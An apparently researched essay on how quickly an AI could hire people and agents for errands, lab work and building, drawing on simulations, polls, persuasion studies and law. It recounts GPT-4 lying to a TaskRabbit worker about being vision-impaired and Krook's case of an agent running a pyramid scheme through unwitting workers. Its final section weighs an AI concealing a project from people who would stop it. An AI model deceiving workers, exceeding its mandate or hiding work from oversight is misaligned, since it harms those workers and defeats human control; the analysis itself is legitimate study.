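To choose such an agent, the AI needs to know how good it is, and agents' skills are hard to observe. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* studies this problem in a simulated market called AI-Work. Agents bid for jobs or spend time training, and the market scores each bid by

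score = reputation^0.6 × (budget / price)^0.4

with some random variation to represent clients' individual preferences. Reputation runs from 0 to 1 and depends on past work, with recent jobs counting most. An agent with a reputation of 0.9 that asks for the full budget gets the same score as one with a reputation of 0.6 that asks for 54 percent of it.

The formula has no term for delivery time. Matching by price and reputation can help an AI find a competent contractor, but an AI that needs work done quickly would also have to score contractors on the deadlines they promise and how reliably they have met past ones.

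Agents can take many jobs at once, so those with the best reputations won a disproportionate share. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone gets the same) towards 1 (one agent gets everything), was 0.70 when the market had one type of job and 0.24 when it had 64. Some concentration could make errands faster, because an agent with a hundred errands an hour in one city can keep couriers on call cheaply. But an agent that can hold a thousand conversations may also accept a thousand errands when it has only a hundred couriers, and its clients would then have to wait without being able to see the queue.

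In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents joined in a single unsanctioned online action, which shows that they can coordinate digitally but not that they can do physical work.

Each extra link in a chain gives somebody another chance to misstate the job, and usually takes a share of the pay. Suppose that a chain leads to a courier on call, that every intermediate agent has an independent 5 percent chance of garbling the instructions, and that each keeps 20 percent of the money. A garbled errand has to start again. For a $40 errand, the invented figures are:

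| Intermediate agents | Chance that the instructions arrive intact | Average time, in minutes | Courier's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, open advertisement | 100 percent | 180.4 | $40.00 |
| 1 | 95 percent | 68.8 | $32.00 |
| 3 | 86 percent | 76.3 | $20.48 |
| 5 | 77 percent | 84.5 | $13.11 |

Even the longest chain is twice as fast as the open advertisement, if the courier still accepts the job. Many couriers would refuse to cross town for $13, and finding someone else could use up all the time saved.

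The same errors cause much longer delays in slow work. If a laboratory round takes 20 days, three intermediate agents, each with a 5 percent error rate, would add more than three days on average. The AI can avoid most of this delay by asking to see the final instructions before anyone starts, which takes it seconds.

Chains of subcontractors also make it harder to learn from mistakes. Suppose a courier leaves a parcel at number 4 because the second agent dropped the words "Flat 12" from the address. The courier followed the instructions and the first agent passed on the right address, so the AI needs a record from everyone in the chain to find out whom to avoid next time. An agent's rating can also mislead. If the agent earned it through one excellent courier who has since left, the rating will stay high until enough later jobs go badly.

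In AI-Work, agents trained more when their pay depended on the quality of their work than when they got a flat fee for each job. If an AI paid an agent for quality, the agent would likewise have more reason to check work it passed on to a courier, because a bad result would reduce its own pay. AI-Work doesn't test this, since its agents do the jobs themselves.

### An errand, an experiment and a building

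For an errand in a city, the fastest contractor is usually a courier company or an agent with couriers on call, because either one removes most of the recruiting time. A delivery robot could also save that time if one were already nearby and someone at the office could load it, but Starship's robots travel at about walking speed, and few of them climb stairs.

For an experiment, the answer depends mainly on whether a cloud laboratory already runs the method. Suppose that staff need 14 days to adapt a new method to the robots, after which a round takes 2 days instead of the 4 it takes a technician. The robots break even after

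14 / (4 − 2) = 7 rounds

For fewer rounds, a technician who follows the AI's plan finishes sooner. If the method is already running, the robots finish sooner from the first round. They also get ahead early when a round contains thousands of tests, because a technician would then need far more than 4 days.

The fastest way to put up a building is to hire a construction company that buys as many ready-made parts as possible from contract manufacturers. Factories can make walls or whole rooms while crews prepare the ground, as they did for the hospital in Wuhan. Robots are useful in those factories because the work repeats, but they are less useful on a building site, which changes every day and needs many trades. That could change if robots become as numerous as the forecasts of robots building robots suggest.

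Other AI agents can help speed up a building project without doing any physical work. In the earlier workshop example, an agent could bring the opening forward by up to 15 days by finding a quicker supplier for the machine or persuading a customer further up the queue to swap places.

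## Whether people will agree and the law will allow it

An AI can't use even the fastest contractor if the contractor's staff turn the job down. They may also hesitate, ask questions or need permission first, which makes recruiting take longer.

The expected delay depends partly on what the workers know. They may know they are working for an AI and what the work is for. They may know about the AI but not the purpose, like a courier carrying a sealed parcel. Or the AI may deceive them about both.

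### What people say and what they do

Most Americans say they wouldn't work under an AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults whether they would be willing to have a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules. Fifteen percent said they would, and 80 percent said they wouldn't.

Suppose that only 15 percent of people would accept the invented errand too, and that the two-hour wait was calculated as if everyone would. If people notice the advertisement at random times, the average wait is 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as long, which is more than 13 hours. The nearest willing worker is also about 2.6 times as far away. The AI can avoid both delays by keeping a worker on call, who has already agreed. Refusals are a bigger problem when the skill is rare. If only one person in a city can repair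 a machine, there is an 85 percent chance that this person will refuse and the AI will have to look in another city.

These figures probably exaggerate the delay. The poll asked about a permanent boss rather than a $40 errand, and people who join a website where AIs hire people have already accepted working for one. People also don't always behave as their survey answers suggest. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk that found no significant difference between workers with AI managers and those with human managers in performance, motivation, sense of fairness or future commitment. Yet in a survey from the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. In other experiments covered by the review, people with an AI manager felt lower in status and had more negative emotions.

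Workers may accept lower pay from an AI than from a human manager. For *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues paid 382 Minecraft players to make virtual pickaxes. After each of three ten-minute rounds, a manager rated the player, and the rating determined the pay. Average pay per round was 29 cents under human managers, 18 cents under one AI, and 11 cents under a harsher AI. Motivation fell under the harsher AI, but the researchers found no clear drop under the other one. They consider this bad news because workers who see an AI as impartial may accept unfair treatment without protest.

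The study's title is stronger than its data justify. The estimated effect on motivation was −0.14 under the harsher AI and −0.07 under the milder one. The 95 percent interval for the milder AI ran from −0.20 to 0.05, which includes −0.14, so it may have discouraged people just as much as the harsher one. The experiment also lasted only about 40 minutes, and the workers couldn't talk to each other. Someone who tolerates a stingy manager for 40 minutes might still quit within a month, which would matter far more for an AI managing a construction project than for one arranging a parcel pickup.

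### What persuasion can add

An AI might also persuade reluctant people. To test this, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Members of the public chatted by text for about ten minutes with either a canvasser or an AI, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

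On average, people who talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated. People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, more than three times the canvassers' effect.

Much of an AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how fast it writes. In related experiments on political opinions, the AI produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An AI that recruits by text could use this advantage fully, but on the phone it would lose most of it, because people can't follow speech at several times the normal speed.

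Such a donation is much weaker evidence than an agreement to work. The participants earned about £12 an hour, or 20 pence a minute, so the AI persuaded them to give up roughly one minute's pay. They decided once, at the same screen, and took no risk. A worker has to travel, work for hours and accept some responsibility, and can change their mind at any point. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect of the AI or the canvassers. One persuasive conversation may therefore not be enough to keep a builder working on a site for six months.

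The researchers also didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so the result is only weak evidence of how people respond to an employer they know is an AI. Wages are already a strong way to persuade people to take a job, so persuasive conversation may mostly let an AI hire the same people for less money.

Some people will refuse an AI's request no matter what it says. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which a software maintainer refused an AI agent's request.

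### A worker misled in 2023

In the best-known case of an AI deceiving a worker, humans did much of the AI's part. *The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals (the testing group that later became METR), explains how OpenAI's GPT-4 hired someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

The researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name, an email address and a debit card with $250. GPT-4 wrote the job description, picked a worker and composed the messages. It had no browser, so a researcher did all the typing and clicking and described each page to it in text.

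The worker opened the account, but GPT-4 faced another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It planned to delegate the puzzle to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced this plan with a statement that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and GPT-4 then asked the worker for help. The worker solved one puzzle and then asked, with a laughing emoji, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker solved a second puzzle, but it had expired by then, and the researcher ended the test.

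GPT-4 told that lie without being instructed to, but the researchers had supplied the false name, so the worker was wrong about the client from the start. The test is good evidence that a 2023 model would deceive a worker to finish a task, but it does little to show that the model could have organised the job alone.

It also doesn't show that lying saved any time. The worker seemed more amused than alarmed, and might have been happy to help a robot that paid. GPT-4 and its human browser operator caused a larger delay. The worker asked which email address to use at 7:13 in the evening, waited about nine minutes for the answer, then opened the account and finished the job within about six minutes, by 7:28. Current agents can use a browser themselves and wouldn't need nine minutes to answer.

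### Who employs the worker

JURIST's July 2026 commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* points out that no legal system recognises an AI as a person, so an AI can't be anyone's employer. The worker's contract has to be with someone else, possibly the developer who built the agent, the company that holds the account, or the website that arranged the job. If it's unclear which, workers who aren't paid don't know whom to sue. Workers are more likely to be paid if the website holds the money in advance, but that doesn't settle who pays if a worker is injured.

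Andon Labs avoided the problem at its San Francisco shop by employing the staff itself and leaving the management to the AI. Such an arrangement takes time to set up, but it only has to be done once, and the law need not slow down each new task after that.

Courts also disagree about when people who get their work through an app count as employees. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their routes, fares and access to the app. France's highest court reversed its earlier position on Uber in July 2025, after the company changed its app. In January 2026, an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion to the UK court. JURIST argues that the case for treating people as employees gets stronger the more exactly an algorithm specifies their work.

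Precise instructions from an AI reduce rework, but they also make it more likely that the AI's operator owes the worker a minimum wage and other protections. These protections mostly add cost, not delay. An operator who kept the instructions vague to avoid them would have more rework.

Rules that require a person to approve an AI's decisions can cause delays. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that European law requires human oversight of some automated decisions, including under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. If a person takes 20 minutes to approve a step in the invented errand, an AI with a worker on call needs 85.4 minutes instead of 65.4. With two such approvals it needs 105.4 minutes, so it loses its advantage over a human manager, who needs 105 minutes with the same worker.

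The legal scholar Joshua Krook, who wrote the paper, thinks that reviewing every decision would make agents very slow. He suggests that people review only critical decisions, but admits that it is often unclear which these are. For example, sending an email is trivial unless it contains a company's secrets. On a long project, the AI can ask for most approvals while other work continues, so a few 20-minute waits would hardly delay the project.

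Payment rules also reduce the number of people an AI can hire. The lawyer in Iran who wrote the JURIST commentary signed up to RentAHuman and learned during registration that its paid tasks weren't available there. This would hardly affect an AI that needs an online task done, because it can choose among people in many other countries. But an AI that needs a photograph of a street in Tehran can't hire anyone through the site to take it.

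### When the worker doesn't know the purpose

UK criminal law generally protects people who don't know that their paid work is part of a crime. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* explains, someone who helps with a crime is guilty only if they know the essential facts that make it one. Deliberately not asking may count as knowing. In an old English case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. He was guilty of murder, but she wasn't, because she didn't know the apple was poisoned. Lawyers call someone in her position an *innocent agent*.

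In the apple case, the blame passed to the man who had planned the killing. If an AI plans a crime, there may be no one to blame, because the law doesn't treat an AI as capable of guilt. In one of Krook's examples, a user tells an agent to make lots of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people who don't realise what they are helping to run. The user never intended a crime, and the developer didn't foresee one.

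Krook asks whether the user, the AI, the developer and the worker would each be liable in five such scenarios. Only one of the 20 answers is a clear yes, for a user who orders a crime. Ten depend on what somebody knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no. This count overstates the gap in the law, because five of the nine are for the AI itself. Even so, an agent with a lawful goal could commit a crime through unsuspecting workers, and then possibly no one would be guilty.

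Workers who suspect nothing have little legal reason to ask what a job is for. To change this, Krook proposes strict liability (guilt without proof of intent) for both users and workers when a risk is common knowledge. He also thinks courts may come to require workers to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents.

Either change would slow down honest AIs as well as dishonest ones. A sensible courier would ask what was in a parcel before agreeing to carry it, and might refuse if the AI had promised its customer not to say. For most jobs the AI could answer in seconds, so the delay would mostly be the time the worker needed to believe the answer. People have applied for dubious jobs on RentAHuman, which suggests that many aren't this careful yet.

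### Open or concealed

An AI that operates openly has a person or company behind it that can sign contracts, apply for permits and deal with established firms, though this takes time at the beginning. An AI that hides what it is doing skips the paperwork, but it can't use most of the contractors that make physical work fast, because a construction company or laboratory usually wants to know who its customer is. It also has to keep its workforce small, because every extra worker makes exposure more likely.

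In an invented comparison, an open AI spends 30 days on permits and contracts and then puts 30 people to work. A concealed one starts at once but dares to use only five. If the workers can divide the labour perfectly, the two need these times:

| Labour needed, in days of one person's work | Open, in days | Concealed, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 32 | 12 |
| 180 | 36 | 36 |
| 600 | 50 | 120 |
| 3,000 | 130 | 600 |

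Concealing a project is faster only if the job takes less than 180 days of labour and requires a permit or a long contract. An ordinary errand requires neither, so the AI would save no time by hiding it. The table also leaves out the risk of exposure, which grows the longer the work takes. If people would stop an AI once they understood its aims, its plan therefore depends heavily on a few helpers being enough.

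Openness should help with recruiting too. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns that if the user behind an AI is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can identify when something goes wrong. Workers therefore have a good reason to prefer an AI backed by a named company.

An AI that operates openly can also avoid asking most workers for their consent. If it hires a construction company, only the managers have to accept an AI as a client, and the bricklayers still answer to their foreman. This may be the easiest way to get work done when 80 percent of Americans don't want an AI supervisor, although some workers would no doubt object if they found out who the client was.

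But when a large project operates openly, people who don't work on it can object. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community by 65 to 24 percent. Of those opposed, 72 percent gave electricity costs as a reason, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. Paying the builders more wouldn't address any of these complaints, though paying part of the neighbours' electricity bills might address the one about costs.
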